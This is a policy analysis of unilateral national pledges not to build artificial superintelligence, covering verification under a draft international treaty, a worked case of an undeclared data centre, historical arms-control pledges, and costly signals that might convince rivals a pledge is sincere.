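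Apart from staff reports, none of these reveals much about better algorithms, because a new training method can be sent in an email. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that in the long run such improvements will probably allow superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

AI-led research is just as hard to detect. A thousand agents designing a better model look the same from outside the building as a thousand agents answering customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. The paper could treat this as a future problem because the models of August 2025 did not clearly seem capable of such research. A year later, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading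 26% of the company's research and development. A state that promises to keep people in charge of AI research now has to let inspectors see a company's logs and talk to its staff.

### The draft international agreement

That draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed plan for checking that a ban is kept. It would start with the United States and China and could last for decades.

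| Subject | What the draft requires | Could one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above 10^24 operations, no further training of existing models above 10^23, and approval for anything above 10^22 | Yes, at home |
| Chip register | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents declared within 120 days, updates every 90 days, 14 days' notice of transfers | Yes |
| Chip factories | Tracking of every new AI chip, and a halt to production where tracking fails | Only for factories on its territory |
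| Use of chips | Continuous checks by inspectors, cameras and power meters, and a shutdown if the checks are inadequate | Yes, if it invites foreign inspectors |
| Research | Bans or monitoring for stronger general training methods, training spread across hidden sites, and better AI chips | Yes, at a high cost to its own researchers |
| Inspections | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in each country | Yes, as a standing invitation |
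| Staff reports | Protection from retaliation, and asylum abroad | Yes, for its own staff and for foreigners who flee to it |
| Enforcement | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | Sanctions, with limited effect |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and removal or destruction of the leaver's large chip clusters | The notice only |

The draft would limit training runs to 10^24 operations, about a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list.

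The limit of 16 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, is meant to make cheating slow without troubling hobbyists. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip sustains about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly two and a half times the speed in the earlier examples, because they assume less precise arithmetic:

time to reach the ban = 10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 years

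This arithmetic is right, but some of the deadlines conflict. The treaty text gives states 120 days to declare and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, but according to an appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would continue into the second year. A large cluster could also break the limit before the dispute procedure finishes. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but 10,000 chips could reach the banned 10^24 operations in 28 hours and pass 4 × 10^24 in five days. This delay is tolerable only because the limit is far below the level that the designers consider dangerous.

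The draft also assumes that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. Ho and colleagues estimate twice that rate, which would mean lowering the training limits sooner than the draft's designers expected. The limits on research are meant to slow this progress. Governments would enforce them by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in risky organisations. This seemed feasible because Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but it will be much less feasible if one researcher can direct thousands of AI agents.

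The worst flaw is the voting rule. Surprise inspections and findings of a breach both need the consensus of the executive council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

Any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions" without waiting for the council. These range from hacking a project to bombing its data centre, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each action afterwards, though the United States or China could again block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues think that spelling out the threat makes it a better deterrent. That may be true among frightened governments that have all signed the same rules, but a state that claimed this right in a national pledge would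 simply be threatening to bomb other countries.

The plan's designers think it would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but they admit that the political will does not exist. In the conference version, they estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up.

A state acting alone can still adopt the draft's register, inspections by invitation and protection for staff, because none of these needs a foreign signature. Publishing so much is a burden, and accepting it also makes the pledge easier to believe. The state could promise not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests for an international agreement. It could also fund better verification tools. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation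 to help lead a consortium that builds and tests them. Tools that both sides have tested would be more credible, and Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on verification together, most recently Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

### Middle powers acting together

Most countries cannot win a race to superintelligence, and few could stop one alone. A country could side with a superpower and hope the superpower wins, which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls "Vassal's Wager". In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, Amadori and colleagues (2025) instead propose a coalition to press the superpowers to accept checks like those in the draft treaty.

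Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed a red line on AI research, all members would respond together, so that the target could not retaliate against one of them alone. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls through sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence under the UN Charter, though few governments are likely to accept that reading of it.

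The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. The population threshold is much harder to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its population. In practice the coalition would need either India, which did not even sign the Call for Control in September, or many other large countries.

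The plan assumes that the superpowers need what the members sell and that the members will stay together under pressure, but both assumptions are doubtful. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply machines and chips that are hard to replace now, but a superpower could probably build its own supply chain within several years. The United States could also threaten members one at a time with tariffs or the loss of military protection. Amadori and colleagues concede that even total isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, a superpower could reach that point before the coalition had finished negotiating.

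Other advisers want middle powers to stay closer to the superpowers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns them against severing valuable partnerships. Forethought's newsletter suggests that they help the United States beat China and use the American need for their help as leverage. A state that had pledged not to build superintelligence could hardly follow Forethought's suggestion, since it would be helping another country build it. Such a state could offer to apply the coalition's trade restrictions once enough other countries agreed to do the same.

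### An undeclared site

Suppose a pledging state publishes a quarterly list of every computing site above 10 megawatts. A foreign research group compares it with commercial satellite images and notices new chillers beside a former aluminium smelter that is not on the list.

The group then looks for other kinds of public traces that *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* lists. It finds that three small companies have imported server equipment to nearby addresses within a month, someone has applied for a bigger grid connection, and a recruiter is advertising for data-centre technicians. None of this proves a breach, because a bank or a bitcoin miner would leave many of the same traces.

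From the chillers, the group estimates 60 megawatts of computing power. Google's Omaha site has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

60 × 840 ≈ 50,000 H100-equivalents

At the slower speed from the earlier examples, that many chips would reach 10^25 operations in about six days. The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. The same power would support about 137,000 of the newer chips that Epoch AI expects in Omaha by 2028.

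The group passes its evidence to its own government, which should ask before it accuses anyone. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If an observer's checks wrongly flagged 2% of them, checking every site once would produce about seven to 27 false alarms. So the government first sends a private query, through an incident channel if the two countries have one, as the United States and China do. It asks who owns the chips, who rents them, how many there are, and how large the largest training run has been. It attaches the commercial images but does not share its own intelligence.

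On the fourth day the pledging state replies that a cloud company registered the smelter as an ordinary data centre, then filled it with AI chips in the spring and never updated the entry. It says customers use the site only to run existing models. This is plausible, since Prometheus changed its purpose in a similar way, but it would also be easy to invent. The state therefore hands over invoices and hourly electricity readings, and invites inspectors. They count the chips and rerun a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results match. Electricity use that rises and falls with the working day suggests customers, whereas weeks at full power suggest training, though a careful cheat could imitate the daily pattern.

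If everything matches, the state corrects its list and fines the owner. If the inspectors find an unlicensed training run, the state has failed to prevent a breach, and its response will determine whether anyone still believes the pledge. It should halt the site, seal the model's weights, prosecute the people responsible and tell other governments what the model can do. If the state refuses to let inspectors in, the other government should share its evidence with allies and then publish it.

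Military sites are the hardest to check because the state may have legitimate secrets there. The draft treaty allows more automated checks and less physical access at such sites. One method is to connect the chips with cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a large new one with 2025 methods. This is only a partial solution because it would not stop AI-led research.

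### When a rival defects

A pledging state may also discover that a rival is building a superintelligence. It can continue to keep its promise, suspend part of it, or withdraw after giving notice. The choice should depend on the evidence:

| What the state has established | Response |
|---|---|
| An unexplained site | Continue, and ask for an explanation |
| A large run that breaks the rival's own promise | Continue, with sanctions and limits on chip sales |
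| A project to build a prohibited system | Suspend the technical limits in the annex for a fixed time |
| A rival close to a superintelligence that it can control | Consider withdrawal after notice |

Continuing to keep the pledge after a rival breaks it is the right default, especially for a country without a leading developer. A state that does so can still act against the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a possible form of deterrence in which each power holds back because it expects others to sabotage a dangerous project, for example by hacking it. Sabotage would not break the pledge, but it could start a war, even if the suspected data center was really a smelter with faulty paperwork.

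A suspension raises only the technical limits, as in the amended third sample pledge, so that the state can train stronger models for work such as finding flaws in its own software. It should end automatically, since officials are rarely quick to restore a limit. A state also cannot fully undo a suspension, because even if it deletes the stronger models, its engineers will remember how they built them. A suspension should therefore require at least two independent sources to confirm the breach.

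Withdrawal makes sense only for a government that expects its rival to control a superintelligence and thinks it could soon control one too. The draft treaty would make a withdrawing state give up its large chip clusters first, so that it could not join the race. No state would impose that condition on itself while a rival was pulling ahead. A worried government is unlikely to honour a notice period much longer than the four months in the third sample pledge.

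A clause for checks and breaches might read:

> (1) Every quarter, [State] will publish the location, owner, main users and capacity of every computing site above 10 megawatts. The authority will lower this figure as algorithms improve. (2) If another government questions a site or a training run, [State] will acknowledge the query within 36 hours, explain within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of a further request. (3) Nobody may punish a person who reports a suspected breach in good faith. (4) If two independent sources confirm that another state is building a prohibited system, [State] may publish the evidence and raise the limits in the annex for 90 days. The old limits then return unless the legislature votes otherwise. (5) Another state's breach does not by itself permit [State] to build a prohibited system.

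The fourth part skips the four months' notice because the increase is temporary. A state that wants to be able to withdraw has to add that option to the fifth part, with the notice period. The second part could expose ordinary companies to foreign spies who pose as inspectors, so the state should agree on a list of acceptable inspectors in advance. As the 10-megawatt figure falls, satellites will become less useful and the register will depend more on sales records and on staff who are willing to talk.

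## How earlier unilateral pledges fared

Foreign governments will judge a promise about superintelligence partly by what happened to earlier promises that states made without a treaty. The best documented of these concern weapons.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to the National Security Archive. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the other two did. It had just finished its most intense series of tests, and the Americans were about to start a series of their own. President Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called it "peculiar" that the Soviet government had promised in "bold headlines" not to test again, then added in "small type" that it might if the American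 series went ahead.

The American series did go ahead. In August, after experts meeting in Geneva had concluded that a detection system was feasible, Eisenhower offered in turn to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Both sides hurried to finish their tests before talks opened on 31 October. On 7 November, Eisenhower disclosed in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union had continued testing after the talks began. He considered himself released from his offer but kept to it anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. If he had applied his condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

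Both countries gave up something valuable, because they could not prove new warhead designs without testing them. But they had not defined "test". During the moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments that each released nuclear energy equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, and the American government decided that these did not count as tests.

The negotiators could not agree on inspections. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would discover how badly they had exaggerated their number of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The American promise expired at the end of 1959 without an agreement. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts. He declared the United States free to test but said it would announce any resumption in advance,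 and that weaker promise was the only American commitment for the next 20 months. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have started preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the first Soviet test.

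The three governments kept up the effort after the collapse, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

### Biological weapons

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, citing their "potentially uncontrollable consequences" (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). His reason is close to the case for a pledge on superintelligence. The United States destroyed its stockpile by 1973 and limited its research to defence. The announcement left the status of toxins unclear, since they are chemicals that living things produce, and Nixon had to extend the ban to them three months later.

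The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and it already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. According to the U.S. State Department, the announcement was also meant to help win the Senate's approval for the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons. The Senate took another five years to approve the protocol, but a new international agreement came sooner. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped that demand in 1971, and on 10 April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention along with the United States and Britain.

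After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and because the convention had no inspectors, other governments could not prove otherwise. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

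Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were just hiding their programme better. The United States had stopped, but it had no good way to show this. The Soviet deception did little strategic damage because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A government that had given up superintelligence could not count on similar protection if its rival secretly built it.

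### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day that "at no time and under no circumstances" would it be the first to use one. It still maintains that promise. China gave up almost nothing by making it in 1964, since attacking either superpower first with a handful of bombs would have been suicidal. Russia exchanged a no-first-use promise with China in 1994, but the United States has never made one, and China's proposals for a treaty among the nuclear powers have failed.

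Rivals may find China's promise less reassuring now that its arsenal is growing. In July 2026, China's third missile test in the Pacific drew attention to uncertainty about its motives, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

On 15 June 1982, the Soviet Union also promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge took effect when its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read it out at the UN. *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1982) noted that Soviet leaders had said the same thing before, but never as a public vow in an international forum. NATO did not reciprocate. It planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe, where the Soviet Union had the larger army.

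Few Western officials believed the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Soviet military documents that came out later included plans for a pre-emptive nuclear strike, according to the encyclopaedia article *No first use*. These plans do not prove that the leaders would have broken their word, because armed forces plan for many things that their governments never intend to do.

In November 1993, after its conventional forces had badly declined, Russia adopted a doctrine that allowed first use of nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times editorial *New Hot Air After Old?* concluded that the 1982 promise had been "hot air" from the start. *World needs 'no first use' pledge by US, Nato and Russia*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, argues more simply that Moscow made the promise while its army was strong and dropped it when the army was weak. Russia lowered its threshold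 for nuclear use further in late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances*.

The second explanation should worry anyone who collects pledges from countries with no leading AI developer. Some of these countries may have one in ten years, and they would then have to give up much more to keep their pledge.

### Anti-satellite missile tests

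In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and astronauts on the International Space Station had to shelter from the debris. On 18 April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". Direct-ascent missiles are launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft rather than from orbit.

The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out how little the United States gave up with this pledge. The country relies on satellites more than any other and gains the most from having less debris in orbit. It had shot down a satellite in 2008 with a converted missile-defence interceptor, but since the Cold War it had not said that it intended to field a dedicated anti-satellite weapon. The pledge's wording also allows it to keep developing one, as long as it does not destroy a real satellite.

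A breach of the American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests would be very hard to hide. China's 2007 anti-satellite test produced more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris, and over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. The State Department called the American pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022).

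Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same promise within six months, and by October 2023, 37 states had made it, including the United States, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023). Only four countries have carried out such tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022), and three of them, China, Russia and India, were not among the 37. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution that called on all countries to stop the tests. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

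Nobody carried out another destructive test in the three years after the American promise, but this is weak evidence that it worked. Four countries had destroyed one satellite each in the 15 years before it, or about 0.27 a year. If tests happen at random at that rate, the chance of three quiet years is:

e^(−0.27 × 3) ≈ 0.45

So there was a 45% chance of seeing the same result if the promise had made no difference at all.

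### Human control of nuclear launches

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, Dawn reported. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

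This was a joint statement rather than a unilateral pledge, and neither government gave up anything it was known to want. It is also barely a promise, because affirming a need does not commit a leader to meeting it, and the statement lacks the "clear and specific terms" that would bind a state in law. Outsiders could not detect a breach either, because no government lets foreigners inspect its launch systems.

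Nearly two years later, two members of the US Congress still thought Trump should get a commitment from Xi that AI would never launch a nuclear weapon by itself, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Perry World House finds that governments have disavowed such launches fairly easily but have made no formal commitments. In a declaration on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

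The AI rivalry continued despite the military understanding that Trump and Xi had reached in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reported that when Bessent described the understanding, he added that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

### How superintelligence compares

| Pledge | Value of what the state gave up | Could outsiders see a breach? | Role of companies | Treaty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
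| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | High | Large tests yes, small underground tests often not | Contractors only | 1963, except for underground tests |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Rarely | Minor | 1972, though the Soviet Union cheated |
| China's no-first-use promise, 1964 | Very low at first, higher now | Only in a war | None | None |
| Soviet no-first-use promise, 1982 | Low until its army declined | Only in a war | None | None |
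| US anti-satellite promise, 2022 | Low | Yes, quickly | Many supported it | None, but a UN resolution |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Almost nothing | No | Minor | None |
| A pledge on superintelligence | Possibly enormous | Large data centres yes, research methods no | They are the likely builders | Unknown |

The biggest difference is the value of what a state gives up. Five of the six earlier promises required states to give up little at the time. The exception, the test moratorium, lasted less than three years and ended when one side decided that it needed to test more than it needed the other side's restraint. A government that believes a controllable superintelligence would bring it wealth and military dominance will feel far more pressure to abandon its pledge than Khrushchev did. A government that expects to lose control of superintelligence will see it as more like the weapons that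 Nixon gave up.

The other unusual feature is that nobody has built a superintelligence. This makes a pledge easier, because there is no stockpile to destroy and no general whose career depends on it. But a government also cannot learn from experience that superintelligence is less useful than it hoped, as the United States had with germ weapons after 25 years of work. A breach could also matter much more, because a state that discovers a rival's finished superintelligence may have no time to catch up. When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, the United States could do the same within two weeks and lose little.

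Work on superintelligence is harder to detect than an anti-satellite weapons test but easier to detect than a germ weapons programme. Foreign governments can see a large data centre from orbit, but a state could hide AI-led research inside an ordinary software company, much as the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat's germ weapons work inside its drug industry.

None of the earlier pledges had to restrain companies that wanted to build what the pledge prohibited. *26 aerospace companies sign statement against destructive anti-satellite tests* reports that Axiom Space and Planet joined the campaign against such tests, but debris from the tests threatens those firms' own spacecraft. Perry World House argues that private involvement can help, because companies' testing standards are already partly public and governments can refer to them in an agreement. It also thinks that armed forces adopt AI slowly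 enough for agreements to keep up. The point about testing standards applies to superintelligence too, but the point about slow adoption is much weaker there, because the pledge is about building a system, which a laboratory can do long before any army has learned to use it.

*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of attempts at nuclear cooperation during the Cold War, found that cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders think in decades, and cheating is hard to hide. A pledge on superintelligence does badly on the first two conditions and has mixed prospects on the third. States could make cheating harder to hide by allowing inspections, though McDonnell warns against inspections so intrusive that they become espionage. The Soviet Union raised that objection in 1958, and AI companies would have a similar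 one because they have model weights to protect.

### Why these cases give no success rate

It is unclear how to judge which of these pledges worked. The test moratorium collapsed, but the talks held during it helped produce a treaty. Nixon's promise held, but the treaty that followed was violated. The Soviet Union never used nuclear weapons first, so strictly speaking it kept its no-first-use pledge until Russia withdrew it.

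Case selection is a more serious problem. Historians write about promises that ended in a treaty or a scandal, and few people remember the ones that quietly lapsed. McDonnell deliberately chose one success, one failure and one case that began well and ended badly, which is a sensible way to look for causes but fixes the success rate in advance. Even if someone had drawn six pledges at random and found that three had worked, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 12% to 88%.

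In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally. The United States went on testing, and he ended the moratorium after 18 months. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. A minister who cites the 1991 pledges should expect an opponent to know about the test moratorium. These are only two cases, and two more could change the impression they give.

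## Answering the charge that the pledge is a stalling tactic

When Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet scientists working on such weapons assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme rather than ended it. A government that pledges not to build superintelligence should likewise expect rivals to suspect that it is trying to slow them down while it catches up or continues in secret. It cannot answer this suspicion by insisting on its good faith, because an insincere government would do the same.

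### What a staller could gain

A country that is behind could use the pledge to slow the leader. Suppose China promised not to build superintelligence and persuaded the United States to promise the same. If American companies then slowed down while Chinese ones kept improving their permitted models, China would close the gap while giving up only a system it could not build yet.

A country that is ahead in AI could use the pledge to preserve its lead. This charge fits a general pause, which would hold every country at its current level, better than it fits a pledge not to build superintelligence. Under the pledge, a country that is behind may still catch up with the leader by building less capable systems. But the charge becomes much stronger if the leader also cuts off the other country's supply of chips.

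Either country could also pledge in public and keep building in secret, which is the most dangerous possibility for its rival. A rival that held back and fell somewhat behind could speed up again, but it might never get the chance if the other country finished a superintelligence first.

### Who has made the charge

Nobody has accused a state of stalling with this pledge, because no state has made it. The best evidence of how rivals might react comes from September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He also asked the US government not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry treated one executive's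 essay as American policy. But Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, had a point when he complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

Other Chinese critics doubted that the companies would slow down at all. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026), thought American companies wanted everyone else to stop "while they keep running". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public. Ma's prediction was too cynical, given the halts at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier, though both were short.

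Li Yuhua (2026), in *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”*, compares the slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the hosts plotted to kill a guest. Li expects that if China accepts shared rules on testing and computing power, they will follow American standards and limit its room to catch up. If China refuses, the United States can accuse it of shirking responsibility for safety. Some poorer countries have a related worry. Roytburg reported that Pakistan told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

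American opponents of a slowdown make nearly the same charge in reverse. Li reports that Trump said China would benefit most from one, and Qi quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, as saying that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. A slowdown cannot improve both countries' positions relative to each other, so at least one side is wrong about who would gain. Some American critics also suspect a domestic motive and, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

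Elon Musk is the usual example of a laggard who wants others to stop. He registered xAI in March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter he signed. Critics suspected him of trying to hold OpenAI back while he caught up. Li makes the same charge about Musk's support for Amodei's essay. Musk may well have feared AI and wanted to build it anyway, but a rival could not tell his motives from his signature.

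### What a rival has to believe

Suppose a rival is deciding whether to match a pledge, and thinks there is a probability *p* that the pledge is sincere. If it is sincere, the rival gains *G* by matching it instead of racing on, because neither side then builds something that it might lose control of. If it is a trick, the rival loses *L* by holding back alone. Matching the pledge is worthwhile on average if:

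*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, so *p* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

If *L* is 3 and *G* is 1, the rival has to be more than 75% sure that the pledge is sincere. The United States and China seem to care about both quantities. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition.

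Even complete trust in the pledge won't persuade another government to stop if it is confident of controlling its own superintelligence, because it would rather race against a sincere opponent than stop alongside it. The pledging state would first have to convince that government of the danger. It could argue, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does, that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of AI ability.

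In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If the Chinese government shares that view, it will see little reason to forgo superintelligence and will look for another motive behind an American pledge.

A rival's belief should change according to how much more often sincere states do something than stallers do. If the rival starts out 50% sure, and 80% of sincere states would make a bare pledge but so would 60% of stallers, then after a pledge its belief rises to:

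(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

That is well below 75%. The table shows what happens when the pledge comes with a burdensome step, such as admitting foreign inspectors. All the percentages are invented because nobody knows the real ones.

| What the rival sees | Sincere states that would do it | Stallers that would do it | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare pledge | 80% | 60% | 57% |
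| A pledge with a step that few stallers accept | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| A pledge with a step that most sincere states also refuse | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| A pledge from a state that cannot build the system | 95% | 95% | 50% |

A state can raise a rival's confidence that its pledge is sincere from 50% to above 75% by making a sacrifice that fewer than about 27% of stallers would make. But the sacrifice must not be so painful that sincere states refuse it too. A very suspicious rival may still be unconvinced. If its confidence starts at 20%, a sacrifice that few stallers would make raises it only to 67%.

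The pledging state can also reduce how much the rival would lose by wrongly trusting the pledge. Suppose inspections would reveal a secret project early enough for the rival to resume its own work, reducing *L* from 3 to 1. The rival would then need to be only 50% sure that the pledge is sincere, and even the bare pledge would be enough. Inspections therefore help even if they provide no evidence of good intentions.

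That protection weakens during a pause as computing power grows. In the worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. These figures depend on assumed values, so a drafter should not copy them into a pledge, but the trend seems right. Even a rival that trusts the pledge in the first year therefore has reason to ask for more inspections by the third.

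The same paper partly answers the fear of losing a lead. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind would initially need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it would have less and less to copy. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, however, it catches up in only 4.4 months.

### Steps that a staller would find hard to copy

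A costly signal is an act that an insincere state would lose too much by imitating, even if a sincere state loses little by it. For example, letting an inspector into a building does a state little harm if the building is empty, but a great deal if it contains a secret superintelligence project.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It finds that simply spending money is a poor way to show the promise is sincere. An aggressive government has even more to gain from calming its rivals than a peaceful government does, so it will spend the money too. A state secretly building superintelligence has the same incentive, because it needs its rivals to stay calm until it finishes.

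Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks enormous today may mean nothing to a state that has become overwhelmingly powerful. A pledge not to build the system helps here, because a state that keeps it never gets that power. But any penalty for breaking the pledge has to take effect before the system works.

| Step | Cost to a sincere state | How a staller could fake it |
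|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Wasted computing time and delayed products | Save the half-trained model and finish it elsewhere |
| Admitting foreign inspectors | Exposure of commercial and military secrets | Show them the declared sites and work at a hidden one |
| Passing a domestic law | Lost investment, and companies that move abroad | Exempt the military, or never enforce the law |
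| Publishing all large computing sites | Help for foreign spies and saboteurs | Leave some sites off the list |
| Depositing assets with a third party | Loss of the assets if the state breaks its promise | Treat the deposit as the price of winning |

Stopping a training run is dramatic but less convincing than it looks. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, abandoning a 29-day run on 100,000 chips just before it finished would waste:

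100,000 × 29 × 24 × $2 ≈ $140 million

Halting a training run partway is limited evidence that a government's pledge is sincere, because a government that expected superintelligence to be worth trillions would accept the cost of the halt to keep its rivals complacent. The halt would be stronger evidence if inspectors sealed the half-trained model and checked what the chips were used for next.

A pledge written into law is harder to reverse than one made in a speech, which helps with what Patell and Guest call "type shift", the risk that a peaceful government gives way to an aggressive one. The law also has to bind companies, because a rival may blame Washington for anything an American company does. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, which a private laboratory had built, as an extension of American state power. But a law needs people at home to defend it, and Patell and Guest doubt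 that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

The most unusual proposal is a deposit. A state would place assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its pledge. Rival powers have rarely tried this, and it would be hard to make the sum large enough. A deposit might still deter a state that was unsure whether its secret project would succeed.

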